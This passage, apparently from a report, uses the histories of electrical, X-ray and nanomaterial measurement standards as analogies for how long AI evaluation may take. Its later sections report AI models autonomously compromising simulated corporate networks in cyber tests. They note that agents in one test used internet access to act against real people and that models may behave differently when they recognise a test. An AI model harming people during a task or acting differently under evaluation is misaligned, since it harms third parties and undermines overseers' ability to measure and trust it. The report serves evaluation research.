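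Comparisons between countries were haphazard at first. American scientists crossing the Atlantic for other reasons often agreed to carry standard coils and cells. The journey could disturb these standards, and some coils that travelled halfway round the world changed by 80 parts per million. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris began frequent comparisons in 1932. Silsbee's records show that some national units had at times drifted by nearly 0.01 percent from the average. That was large by the standards of 1910 but hundreds of times smaller than the 6 percent differences of the telegraph era.

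On 1 January 1948 the laboratories gave up the recipes and returned to absolute units, 85 years after the British committee had recommended them. Scientists could by then make absolute measurements accurately enough to check the coils directly. The ohm defined by mercury turned out to be about 0.05 percent too large.

Quantum physics later removed the need to carry coils between laboratories. When microwaves reach a junction between two superconductors, the voltage across it can take only certain values, which depend on the microwave frequency and a constant of nature. Resistance behaves similarly in a very thin, cold layer of material in a strong magnetic field. Laboratories had used the voltage effect since the 1970s, but with slightly different values for the constant, so some national volts differed by several parts per million. On 1 January 1990 they adopted common values for this constant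 and the corresponding constant for resistance, and any well-equipped laboratory could then reproduce the same volt and ohm.

Factories mostly relied on local laboratories. *Suggested Practices for Electrical Standardizing Laboratories* (Silsbee, 1956) reports that private calibration laboratories in the United States grew markedly in number and scope after the Second World War. This growth made good calibration much easier to obtain, but it doesn't show how accurate each laboratory was.

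### From reddened skin to the röntgen

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by 1896 people knew they could cause injury. Doctors judged the dose partly by how much it reddened the skin. This was a poor measure because the redness appeared only after the exposure and some people's skin is more sensitive. They also used chemical tablets that changed colour, strips of photographic film and selenium cells. Lauriston Taylor, who ran the National Bureau of Standards' X-ray group from 1927, wrote in the Bureau's *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that only rough, empirical relationships connected these methods.

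Injuries made the problem urgent. A powerful and reliable new X-ray tube reached its first doctor's office in 1913, and military doctors used such tubes heavily during the First World War. Hundreds of doctors and technicians were severely injured or died. By the end of the war, the profession feared it might have to give up X-rays unless it found better protection.

Radiologists devoted the opening scientific session of their first international congress, in London in 1925, almost entirely to units and standards. France and Germany each had a unit called R, but one German R equaled about 2.25 French R, and the ratio changed with the wavelength of the X-rays. A doctor who read a French prescription for 1,000 R and gave 1,000 German R would have more than doubled the dose.

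The second congress, in Stockholm in 1928, agreed on the röntgen as a unit for measuring X-rays. X-rays knock electrons out of the atoms in air, and these electrons knock out more, leaving the air electrically charged. One röntgen is the amount of X-rays that frees one electrostatic unit of charge (an older unit, about a third of a billionth of a coulomb) in a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure. The temperature matters because a cubic centimetre holds about 7 percent more air at 0 °C than at 18 °C, the temperature in an earlier German definition. The French scientist Paul Villard had proposed in 1908 to measure X-rays by the charge they produce in air, but laboratories hardly used the method before 1920.

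A free-air ionization chamber turns this definition into a measurement:

1. A narrow beam of X-rays enters a box of ordinary air through a hole of known area.
2. The beam passes between two parallel metal plates without touching them. The plates are far enough apart for the freed electrons to use up their energy in the air before they reach a plate.
3. A high voltage pulls the charge to the plates. Guard plates on each side of the collecting plate keep the electric field straight, so the collecting plate gathers charge only from the air directly in front of it.
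4. The scientist divides the charge by the volume of air that produced it, which is the area of the hole times the length of the collecting plate.

If the hole is 8 millimetres wide, its area is about 0.5 square centimetres. With a collecting plate 5 centimetres long, the volume is about 2.5 cubic centimetres, and one röntgen frees about 2.5 units of charge. A 1 percent error in the width of the hole causes a 2 percent error in the area, and therefore in the dose. The scientist also has to correct for the temperature and pressure of the air, and for X-rays that the air absorbs or scatters, as Wyckoff and Attix explain in *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers*.

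Early chambers were much less accurate. One at Harvard read 10 to 15 percent too low because of its design. The first German national standard used compressed air to save space and read up to 15 percent too low because some of the charged particles recombined before they reached the plates. Taylor's first experiments in Washington showed that placing the plates too close together, or too close to the walls of the box, could make the result uncertain by 25 percent.

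### The comparison of 1931

A full-sized chamber was too bulky to take abroad. Taylor borrowed an idea from colleagues who were building an instrument to measure high voltages, and put fine wires around the edges of the chamber to keep the field straight. The chamber could then be three or four times smaller in most dimensions and light enough to move with one hand. In 1931 Taylor took it to England, Germany and France.

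At the National Physical Laboratory, the first readings agreed closely. The next day the scientists compared the two sets of equipment part by part and found several differences, the largest in the measured area of the hole in the British equipment. The close agreement had apparently been partly luck, because errors had cancelled out. After corrections, the standards agreed to about 1 percent. In Berlin, where the German laboratory had replaced its compressed-air chamber, the difference was just over half a percent. The French standard in Paris was a small chamber that the radiologist Iser Solomon had calibrated with radium. Its readings differed from Taylor's by a factor of about 2.2 because the units were different. Solomon then adopted the free-air chamber, and the Bureau later sent a copy.

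The comparison was a great success, but the British equipment went up to only 143 kilovolts, so the agreement did not show that Taylor's small chamber was accurate at higher voltages. In the early 1950s, scientists found that the chamber read about 2 percent too low at 200 kilovolts, the highest setting it was meant for.

NIST still uses free-air chambers. O'Brien (2024) describes how NIST converts the charge they measure per kilogram of air into energy per kilogram, using 33.97 joules per coulomb. Most hospitals have never owned a free-air chamber. ORAU's *Herb Parker's Free Air Ionization Chamber for X-Ray Measurements* describes one that a physicist built at a Seattle hospital around 1937, but notes that people rarely encounter the instrument in practice. Hospitals instead use small, robust chambers that another laboratory has calibrated.

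### What hospitals did with the standard

The agreement of 1931 did not ensure that patients received the right dose. Treatment machines soon moved beyond the range of the standards. Andrée Dutreix, a physicist at a cancer hospital near Paris, recalls in the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter* (2010) having to measure the beam of a 25-million-volt machine in the 1950s with chambers calibrated at 200,000 volts. The handle of each chamber contained some extra air behind a millimetre of lead. The lead kept out the weaker X-rays very well, but stronger ones passed through it and caused large errors. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

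The röntgen also did not quite meet doctors' needs, because it describes the charge that X-rays produce in air, whereas the effect on a tumour depends on the energy the tumour absorbs. A unit for absorbed energy, the rad, came into use in 1953, and the gray replaced it in 1975. Hospitals therefore had to apply several correction factors to convert a reading in röntgens to a dose in a patient, and they could make a mistake with each one.

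Postal audits showed how many mistakes hospitals made. Since 1969 the IAEA and the World Health Organization have checked hospitals' radiation doses by post, mostly in poorer countries. For most of that time they used capsules of a crystalline powder that stores energy from radiation and glows when heated. The hospital gave the capsule a stated dose, usually 2 grays, in a container of water and posted it back. The IAEA then heated the powder and calculated the dose from the light. A difference of more than 5 percent from the hospital's figure leads to an investigation. Even a 5 percent error may greatly affect a treatment's outcome.

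Hans Svensson, who ran the IAEA's dosimetry section from 1987 to 1994, describes how accuracy declined along the calibration chain from national laboratories to hospitals. In 45 tests between 1982 and 1992, national laboratories with primary standards gave the IAEA's capsules a known dose. The IAEA's readings had almost no average error and a standard deviation of 0.8 percent. The laboratories that calibrate hospitals' instruments did worse, with errors of more than 3.5 percent in about a tenth of 230 tests. Hospitals did much worse. Of 686 treatment centres with data up to 1987, about half were wrong by more than 5 percent, and 11 percent were wrong by more than 20 percent. This was more than 50 years after the national standards had agreed with each other to within about 1 percent.

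The large errors usually had simple causes. Hospital staff made arithmetic mistakes, used the wrong correction factors or adjusted incorrectly for air temperature and pressure. Together these could produce an error of 25 percent. On one visit, Svensson found that a country's only cobalt machine was not moving its radioactive source into place because of a faulty mechanism. The staff thought they had treated their patients, but the patients had received no radiation.

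Some hospitals had misunderstood the instructions for the capsule, so not every bad result meant that patients had received the wrong dose. The results also cover different hospitals from year to year, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. In the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter* (2019), the share of results within 5 percent rises from about half in the early years to 65–70 percent in the early 1990s and 96–97 percent by 2018. Follow-up tests raise it to about 99 percent. Since 1996 the IAEA has told hospitals when they fail the first test but not how large the error is, so they can't simply adjust their answer to match.

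The audits' contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. In the ten years to 2018, 96 percent of regular participants' results were acceptable, compared with 88 percent of newcomers', but regular participants may also be better run. Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues (2020) examined 13,756 results in *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* and found that newer machines, modern procedures and more expert staff were also associated with better accuracy. For machines over 20 years old, fewer than 80 percent of results were acceptable.

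Richer countries had problems too. The Radiological Physics Center in Houston checks hospitals that take part in cancer trials, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each year around 2010, about 150 of the roughly 750 hospitals it had visited had at least one beam outside its limits, although only 5 or 6 percent of American beams failed on the first measurement. *Quality Assurance Network in Central Europe* reports that, of 129 beams tested from 1994, 78 percent were off by no more than 3 percent and 11 beams were off by more than 6 percent. Almost half of the 47 hospitals had not had an outside audit in the previous five years. More recently, *Assessment of dose reliability in radiotherapy practices in Türkiye* found errors of 4 to 5 percent at about a quarter of the country's centres, which leaves them little room for further error.

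### What set the pace

A lack of theory explains little of the delay. Weber's work was 10 years old when the British committee first met, and Villard's proposal was 20 years old when radiologists adopted the röntgen. Theory mattered most when laboratories disagreed, because scientists could calculate how far apart the plates of a chamber had to be or work out why compressed air gave a low reading. Doctors who disagreed about how red a patient's skin should become had no calculation they could use to decide who was right.

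A reference for electricity was also much easier to share than one for X-rays, because a laboratory could post a coil of wire, but an X-ray beam exists only while the tube is on. Radium samples could also be sent between laboratories. Marie Curie prepared a standard sample after a congress in 1910, and by the end of 1913 the British and American laboratories were comparing commercial samples with their own standards. Radium cost about $70,000 a gram, so doctors had a strong financial reason to check that they had received what they paid for. For X-rays, scientists had to carry the measuring instrument from country to country, and large-scale checks of hospitals became practical only when the IAEA had a cheap capsule it could post.

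A lack of money delayed X-ray measurement in the United States for several years. In 1924 the Bureau's X-ray laboratory had one scientist and almost no equipment, although radiologists and manufacturers were urging it to do more. One radiologist told a meeting of colleagues that Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, would welcome as many letters as they wanted to send supporting a larger budget. Congress eventually paid for equipment and salaries, and Taylor joined in 1927. The first comparison with Europe followed four years later, so a small, determined group could work quickly once it had funds.

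Hospitals took much longer to improve, partly because they seldom found out about their mistakes. A telegraph company that misjudged the position of a fault learned of its mistake when the repair ship found an undamaged cable. Radiologists could see the burns on their own hands. But if a hospital gave every patient 10 percent too little radiation, some cancers that a full dose would have cured would return, and the doctors could not tell these from the cancers that would have returned anyway. The hospital needed an outside check to find the error, and there were never enough. The IAEA could audit only 100 to 150 beams a year until it automated its readings in 1998. It then managed 300 to 400, but by 2019 hospitals were asking for 700 to 800.

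## How long nanomaterial measurement took and how the fields compare

Telegraph engineers and radiologists worked for decades before anyone organised the measurement of resistance or X-rays, but governments began developing measurements for nanomaterials while the industry was still young. Nanomaterials consist of particles or structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one direction (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers use them in products such as paint, cosmetics and batteries.

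In *25 years of research and regulation*, Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025) explain why particle size matters for safety. Some very small particles can pass from the lungs into the blood, and some, but not all, are more toxic than larger grains of the same substance. Regulators therefore wanted to know the size of a product's particles before judging its risks.

### An early start

President Clinton launched the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research. Its first strategic plan, in 2004, listed responsible development as one of four goals. NIST began taking leading roles in ISO's nanotechnology committee in 2005, according to *NIST Nanotechnology Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Program* (Kaiser and Hackley, 2018).

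The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes test guidelines for chemicals. If a laboratory follows a guideline and the OECD's rules of good laboratory practice, every participating country has to accept its data. Countries can therefore share test results, much as companies can share a tool that the FDA has qualified. According to slides from the Nanotechnology Industries Association (2018), the OECD's chemicals committee first discussed nanotechnology in November 2004. The OECD set up a working party in 2006, and from 2007 to 2013 it ran a programme that tested 11 types of nanomaterial, partly to find out which existing guidelines suited them.

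The working party also reviewed 24 guidelines for testing harm to the environment. It found in 2009 that their basic principles were sound, but that none gave enough advice on preparing the particles, checking that they stayed the same during a test or measuring the dose (*EU Regulation of Nanobiocides*).

Meanwhile, the US National Cancer Institute paid NIST $1 million a year for three years to work out how to measure particles intended for cancer treatment. In January 2008 NIST issued three reference materials, gold spheres about 10, 30 and 60 nanometres across, suspended in water. Laboratories soon measured the spheres in a comparison that supplied precision figures for an industry standard, as Lab Manager's *Multi-Laboratory Study Sizes Up Nanoparticle Sizing* reported.

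NIST then ran a wider programme on nanomaterial safety from 2009 to 2016. It had about $21 million in dedicated funds, plus money from NIST's own divisions, and more than 90 researchers took part. NIST ended up with nine reference materials, including the gold, and 24 published protocols.

### Why the work was hard

The size of a particle depends on how a laboratory measures it. NIST's *Reference Material 8012 Gold Nanoparticles, Nominal 30 nm Diameter* gives results from six techniques for the same batch of gold:

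| Technique | State of the particles | Average diameter (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic force microscopy | Dry, on a surface | 24.9 ± 1.1 |
| Scanning electron microscopy | Dry, on a surface | 26.9 ± 0.1 |
| Transmission electron microscopy | Dry, on a surface | 27.6 ± 2.1 |
| Differential mobility analysis | Dry, in a gas | 28.4 ± 1.1 |
| Dynamic light scattering (backscatter) | In liquid | 28.6 ± 0.9 |
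| Small-angle X-ray scattering | In liquid | 24.9 ± 1.2 |

The largest value is 15 percent above the smallest, and their intervals do not overlap. The techniques measure different things. Atomic force microscopy measures the height of a dried particle, while in dynamic light scattering a diameter is calculated from the way particles move in liquid. NIST therefore assigned a separate reference value to each technique instead of averaging the results, so a laboratory has to compare its result with the value for the technique it used.

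Gold spheres are an easy case. An irregular particle's longest and shortest widths differ, and Rasmussen and colleagues show that the same powder can count as a nanomaterial or not depending on which width the laboratory uses. Clumps also complicate classification, because some legal definitions count a clump as one particle, some count every particle inside it, and others ignore clumps.

Particles can also change when scientists put them into the liquid for a test, so toxicologists may be exposing cells to a somewhat different material from the original powder. Xia, Hamilton and colleagues (2013), in *Interlaboratory Evaluation of in Vitro Cytotoxicity and Inflammatory Responses to Engineered Nanomaterials*, used a titanium dioxide powder whose particles were about 24 nanometres across under an electron microscope. In water, they measured 209 nanometres by light scattering, probably because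 the particles had clumped. Twelve percent of their zinc oxide dissolved after a day in water, and 32 and 35 percent dissolved in two liquids used for growing cells.

The number of materials also kept growing. One chemical can yield many nanomaterials with different sizes, shapes and coatings, and each may need its own safety data. NIST recognised that it could never measure every combination, so it focused on giving other laboratories the means to measure their own. In 2018 the OECD working party also took on newer and more complex "advanced materials". In a progress report, the OECD (2025) calls much of this work "a moving target".

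### What the laboratory comparisons found

Ten laboratories in the United States and Europe took part in an early comparison of particle size measurements (Roebben, Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues, 2011). The laboratories could reproduce one another's results for well-dispersed particles of one size if they followed detailed protocols, but not for clumped particles.

Hole, Sillence and colleagues (2013), in *Interlaboratory comparison of size measurements on nanoparticles using nanoparticle tracking analysis (NTA)*, showed that a shared protocol can bring laboratories' results much closer together. The technique films particles jittering in a liquid and calculates each diameter from how far the particle moves. When twelve laboratories used their own procedures, the standard deviation between their results averaged 38.5 percent of the measured size. It fell to 11.4 percent when they measured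 the same four materials with a shared protocol, and to about 4 percent in two later rounds with further improvements.

The later rounds used different samples, so the fall from 38.5 to 11.4 percent is the fairer measure of the protocol's effect. It may still slightly overstate that effect, because the organisers discarded 6 of the 48 results in the second round and none in the first. The instrument's manufacturer also distributed the protocols and analysed the data. But the fall is too large for these problems to explain all of it. The AI institutes saw something similar in 2024 when they corrected their set-ups for a mathematics benchmark.

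*Metrological Protocols for Reaching Reliable and SI-Traceable Size Results* points out that earlier comparisons almost always used round, uniform particles that disperse easily. Commercial products are harder to measure. In *Particle size analysis of pristine food-grade titanium dioxide and E 171*, seven laboratories measured a white food colouring and two kinds of sweets that contained it. The standard deviation between laboratories was 8 to 12 percent for the average diameter, but about 18 percent for the share of particles under 100 nanometres, which is the figure a regulator may need to decide whether the colouring is a nanomaterial.

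Cell tests were harder still. Xia and colleagues compared eight laboratories, first using each laboratory's own procedures and then using shared ones. They found that particles left in the dish distorted the optical reading of how many cells were alive, and fixed this by spinning the particles to the bottom and moving the liquid to a clean dish. The error between laboratories fell by about 30 percent (interval 5 to 51 percent), a much smaller improvement than Hole and colleagues achieved for size.

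NIST later worked with laboratories in Europe and Asia on the same kind of cell test. They traced differences in results to the identity of the cells and to how staff rinsed them and dispersed the particles. This work led to an ISO standard. *Standardization of an in vitro assay matrix to assess cytotoxicity* describes a 2017 European comparison in which this test was reproducible, with standard deviations of 5 to 30 percent between laboratories, but several tests for inflammation and cell death varied unacceptably.

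### A guideline after 22 years

By 2016 the OECD still had no guideline for testing nanomaterials' effects on the environment. Writing guidelines takes a great deal of expert time, which the OECD depends on its members to provide. In 2017, during Malta's presidency of the EU Council, a group of mostly European countries formed the Malta Initiative to get more guidelines written. Germany's environment ministry explains in a concept paper that the existing guidelines generally applied to nanomaterials but left out some of the information regulators needed.

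The OECD adopted Test Guideline 125, on particle size, on 30 June 2022. According to *OECD-Guideline*, a page from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, it closed an important gap because the OECD had no harmonised guideline for the purpose. OECD's *Test No. 125* lists eight methods for particles from 1 to 1,000 nanometres, including all six that NIST had used on its gold particles. The guideline standardises several ways of measuring size without declaring one correct. The OECD replaced the first version, *Testing of Chemicals Particle Size and Particle Size Distribution of Nanomaterials* (2022), after a year.

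The OECD completed 15 projects on nanomaterial testing between 2017 and 2024 and had another 15 documents in draft in 2025. Ten of the 15 governments and other authorities that answered its survey said the guidelines still did not cover everything they needed.

Regulators acted before the guidelines were ready. All 15 respondents had adapted their existing chemicals laws or management systems. The European Union amended its main chemicals law in 2018 to require companies to provide separate information on the nanoscale forms of a substance. In the United States, neither the FDA nor the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a definition of "nanomaterial". The FDA may look at products with particles as large as 1,000 nanometres, because unusual effects can also occur above 100 nanometres. Japan regulates each substance regardless of particle size and asks companies to report voluntarily on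 how they manage nanomaterials.

*Towards harmonisation of testing of nanomaterials for EU regulatory requirements* stresses that a guideline can be usable even if it needs improvement, and that laboratories were already working around many of the gaps. An AI regulator could likewise accept imperfect evaluations, as long as developers described their methods and the regulator asked for more evidence where the methods were weak. But chemicals regulators already had laws that required safety data, whereas an AI regulator in the United States would need a new law to require it.

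### The fields side by side

The table combines these dates with those for electricity, radiation and the FDA's drug development tools. The numbers in brackets are years since the starting date. Dashes mark milestones that do not apply to the FDA's tools, which measure many different things.

| Milestone | Electrical resistance | Ionizing radiation | Nanomaterial size | FDA tools | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
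| Starting date | About 1840, telegraph | 1896, medical X-rays | 2000, US initiative | 2004, Critical Path report | 2022, ChatGPT |
| Organised work on measurement begins | 1861 (21) | 1925 (29) | 2005 (5) | 2005 (1) | 2023 (1) |
| An official body accepts a unit or method | 1881 (41) | 1928 (32) | 2022 (22) | 2008 (4) | Not yet (4) |
| National laboratories have a reference | 1887–1901 (47–61) | Mid-1920s (about 30) | 2008 (8) | – | Not yet (4) |
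| Laboratories in several countries agree closely | 1910 (70) | 1931 (35) | 2011, simple particles (11) | – | 2024, one easy benchmark (2) |
| Most ordinary users get good enough results | By the 1950s (about 110) | 2000s (about 110) | Not yet (26) | Not yet (22) | Not yet (4) |

The figures depend heavily on the starting dates. The FDA's first acceptance came 4 years after the Critical Path report, but 46 years after the 1962 law requiring companies to show that their drugs worked. The starting dates for nanomaterials and AI could also be set earlier, since manufacturers used very small particles long before 2000 and people used AI long before ChatGPT. The milestones aren't equivalent either. The röntgen was a general unit for X-rays, while the FDA's first acceptance covered seven kidney markers for voluntary use in rat studies.

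Counting from the start of organised work is somewhat safer. By that count, the first accepted unit or method took 20 years for electricity, 3 for radiation, 17 for nanomaterial size and 3 for the FDA's tools. But the two 3-year figures leave out earlier research, such as Villard's 1908 proposal for measuring X-rays.

**An optimistic analogy** gives AI evaluation the same 3 years that radiation and the FDA's tools took. Organised work on AI evaluation began in 2023, so the first accepted method would be due in 2026. This assumes that the method has a narrow use, that most of the research behind it already exists and that an authority is ready to accept it. The third assumption is false, because no regulator yet qualifies AI evaluations for any developer to use. If a regulator began taking applications in 2028, for example, the same 3 years would put the first accepted method in 2031.

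**A pessimistic analogy** is with nanomaterials and electricity, which took 17 to 20 years to reach a first accepted method. At that pace, AI would have one between 2040 and 2043. For radiation and electricity, most ordinary laboratories got good results roughly 80 to 90 years after organised work began, which for AI would mean the early 2100s. Both estimates assume that AI is as hard to measure as these earlier subjects and that evaluators learn nothing from other fields.

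The second of those assumptions is too pessimistic. Nanomaterial scientists already had the metre, national laboratories, and agreed procedures for calculating uncertainty and comparing results between laboratories. They had a reference material 3 years after organised work began, compared with at least 26 years for electricity, but needed another 14 years to get an official method for measuring size. These advantages shortened the early stages much more than the later ones.

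### Why AI may go faster or slower

A laboratory can rerun many AI benchmarks in hours, while Xia and colleagues had to grow cells for a day and expose them to particles for another. Hole and colleagues' particle-size comparison took about two months per round. AI evaluators could finish a round in a week or two if they had staff ready to investigate differences in the results.

Laboratories can also copy digital test items perfectly. NIST had its 30-nanometre gold made in a single 8-litre batch, sealed it in glass ampoules and tested samples from 11 of them to check that they matched. Freezing ruins the gold, and the reference values in NIST's 2015 report expired in 2018. An open-weight model does not spoil, and every laboratory can check that it has an identical copy. But laboratories can run identical copies differently, as Korea and Singapore did in their tests of agents.

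AI can already do part of the work too, such as searching test transcripts for faults and marking answers, although people have to check it. However, much of the time goes on things that AI cannot readily speed up. For the FDA's biomarkers, the median times for the stages up to an accepted plan add up to 52 months, 32 of which the applicant spends preparing the plan. If AI cut those 32 months to 3, the total would still be 23 months because the FDA's reviews would take as long as before. A human uplift study also needs volunteers, and if they take part for two weeks, AI cannot shorten that time.

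AI evaluation has progressed more slowly partly because evaluators have no theory of the quantity they want to measure. When two techniques give different sizes for a gold particle, physicists can usually work out why. Hole and colleagues, for example, used a technique that calculates a particle's diameter from its movement, the temperature and the viscosity of the liquid. If a laboratory gets the temperature wrong, it can use the same equation to work out the error in the diameter. AI evaluators have no comparable equation for how much a model's chemistry score should change when they give the model a better search tool.

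AI models also change faster than nanomaterials. A silver particle made in 2008 is still useful for studying silver particles today, but a validation study of a 2023 chatbot may reveal little about current chatbots.

AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and evaluators cannot yet correct for this. Zinc oxide dissolves in a cell culture whether or not anyone is studying it, so a chemist can measure how much has dissolved and correct for it.

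The reasons to expect speed apply mainly to early milestones, such as sharing reference models and comparing laboratories, while the reasons to expect delay apply mainly to showing that a score predicts harm and keeping that evidence current. A government could reasonably expect reference models and regular comparisons within a few years, but should plan to fund validation for at least 15 years. NIST's nanomaterial programme closed six years before the OECD adopted its guideline on size.

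### The missing failures

All four older cases produced at least some measurements that people came to rely on, so their durations are a biased guide. People seldom write histories of failed efforts, and such efforts would have no date in most rows of the table.

Efforts to agree on a measure of dose for nanomaterials have stalled. Toxicologists normally state a dose by mass, but mass may be the wrong measure if harm depends on the particles' surface area or number. One microgram of particles 20 nanometres wide contains 1,000 times as many particles as one microgram of particles 200 nanometres wide, and has 10 times the surface area. If the smaller particles kill five times as many cells per microgram, they are five times as toxic by mass, half as toxic by surface area and a two-hundredth as toxic per particle.

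Rasmussen and colleagues report that 25 years of research have produced no definitive conclusion about which measure is best. Laboratories can weigh particles very accurately and often count them well, but they will not learn which quantity determines the harm by measuring more accurately. AI evaluators could face the same problem. A model's danger might depend on its best performance with expert prompting, its average performance with ordinary users or how cheaply someone can run it thousands of times. Each measure could rank the same models differently, and evaluators could spend decades improving all three without learning which one to use.

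## Keeping evaluations valid as models change

A test can become useless while people are still validating it, because new models may all reach the top score or learn to do things the test's makers never planned for. Evaluators can try to update their tests faster, and governments can try to slow AI development.

### How quickly models and tests turn over

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a stronger model arrived about every two months. It also released two cheaper models later in September, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

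Benchmarks last only slightly longer than that. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. By September 2026 models had reached 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

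*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises benchmark makers to aim for a starting score between 0.1 and 10 percent for frontier models, and considers a benchmark useless if the top model scores 80 percent at launch. FrontierMath's starting score was within the recommended range, but the benchmark still lasted only 22 months.

The table compares these times with the time it takes to build or validate a test. The last column assumes one new model every two months.

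| Process | Months | New models from one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building the UK institute's hardest simulated network | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| FDA's target for reviewing a full qualification package | 10 | 5 |
| FrontierMath, from release to 94 percent | 22 | 11 |
| Fastest earlier fields, from organised work to a first accepted method | 36 | 18 |
| FDA biomarkers, median times up to the final package | 52 | 26 |

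The biomarker figure is a harsh comparison because staff shortages and a lack of deadlines caused much of the delay. But even if an AI regulator and its applicants did the same work ten times as fast, the developer would release two more models before they finished.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

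The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's multi-step cyber test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute warned that tests on networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

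A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily explain a rise from 3 to 6. But the new version also completed the institute's other network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier networks contained a weak route for models to find, whereas Zero Energy had no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models beat it in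 every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive said the team had expected the network to hold for much longer.

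The test conditions matter a great deal for interpreting this result. The institute tested the models without the anti-hacking safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They started without passwords, but in roughly the position of an attacker already inside the network.

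The result therefore doesn't show that either model could break in from outside or avoid being caught. It also doesn't show the limit of what they can do. The institute describes it as "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models. With 95 percent confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05, and 11 in 11 imply at least 76 percent. Speed on the network still distinguishes the models, since the newer one took little more than a third as long.

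A reassuring result can go out of date just as quickly. In September, the testing company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on two of Irregular's groups of hacking tasks but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). By December, the UK institute had reported that the same model succeeded on a hardened network. Irregular was not necessarily wrong, because the two targets were different and the institute's mistake helped the model. But a company that had treated Irregular's finding as a general limit would have had to reconsider within about three months.

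Testing such models safely also takes time. In August the AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cyber test had used their internet access to act against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls and could resume most testing only around the end of September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month.

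### Approving the procedure and changing the contents

Influenza viruses change too fast for anyone to run a large trial of every new vaccine. The World Health Organization recommends strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Regulators have already licensed each manufacturer's process for growing, purifying and checking the vaccine, so the manufacturer can switch to the new strains without repeating the trials that showed the vaccine works. For each new strain, official laboratories prepare reference materials that manufacturers use to measure how much active ingredient a dose contains.

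Manufacturers need about six months to make the flu vaccine, and the virus can change in the meantime. In the winter of 2014–15, the vaccine was manufactured correctly, but the main strain had drifted away from the one it contained. It reduced illness in the United States by only about 19 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent in seasons with a good match.

An AI regulator would be doing much the same if it qualified a procedure for writing questions rather than the questions themselves. New questions can let a benchmark measure improvement again after a model has reached the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting flaws in software. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped because the model had seen the old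 flaws in training, because the new flaws are harder, or for some other reason. The procedure would have to control the difficulty before anyone could compare the two scores.

The analogy with influenza is also imperfect because a new strain causes much the same illness as the old one and the vaccine works against it in the same way, whereas a new model may succeed by a method nobody has seen before. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not observed on its networks before. A procedure that only replaced old software flaws with new ones of the same kind might have missed this.

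The FDA has another arrangement for products that change, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the agency finalised guidance on it for devices with AI two years later. Suppose a company makes software that looks for tumours in mammograms and expects to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. In its original application, the company describes that change, the tests it will run, the results the software must achieve, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release the retrained software without a new application, provided it passes those tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the company can't use the plan to give the software a new purpose.

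The keeper of an approved AI test could agree on a similar plan with a regulator. The plan might allow new questions produced by the same procedure, or a new judge model that agrees with human graders at least as well as the old one. The institute's proposed changes to Zero Energy show where the limits of such a plan might lie. Correcting the faulty access setting would be an ordinary repair. But the institute also wants to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. That would replace one measurand with two, and a regulator would want to decide again what each result can be used for.

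Such a plan can cover only changes that someone has foreseen. This is reasonable for a mammogram detector, which is still used to find tumours after each update, but a developer of general-purpose models can't list in advance everything its next model will be able to do.

### Linking a new test to an old one

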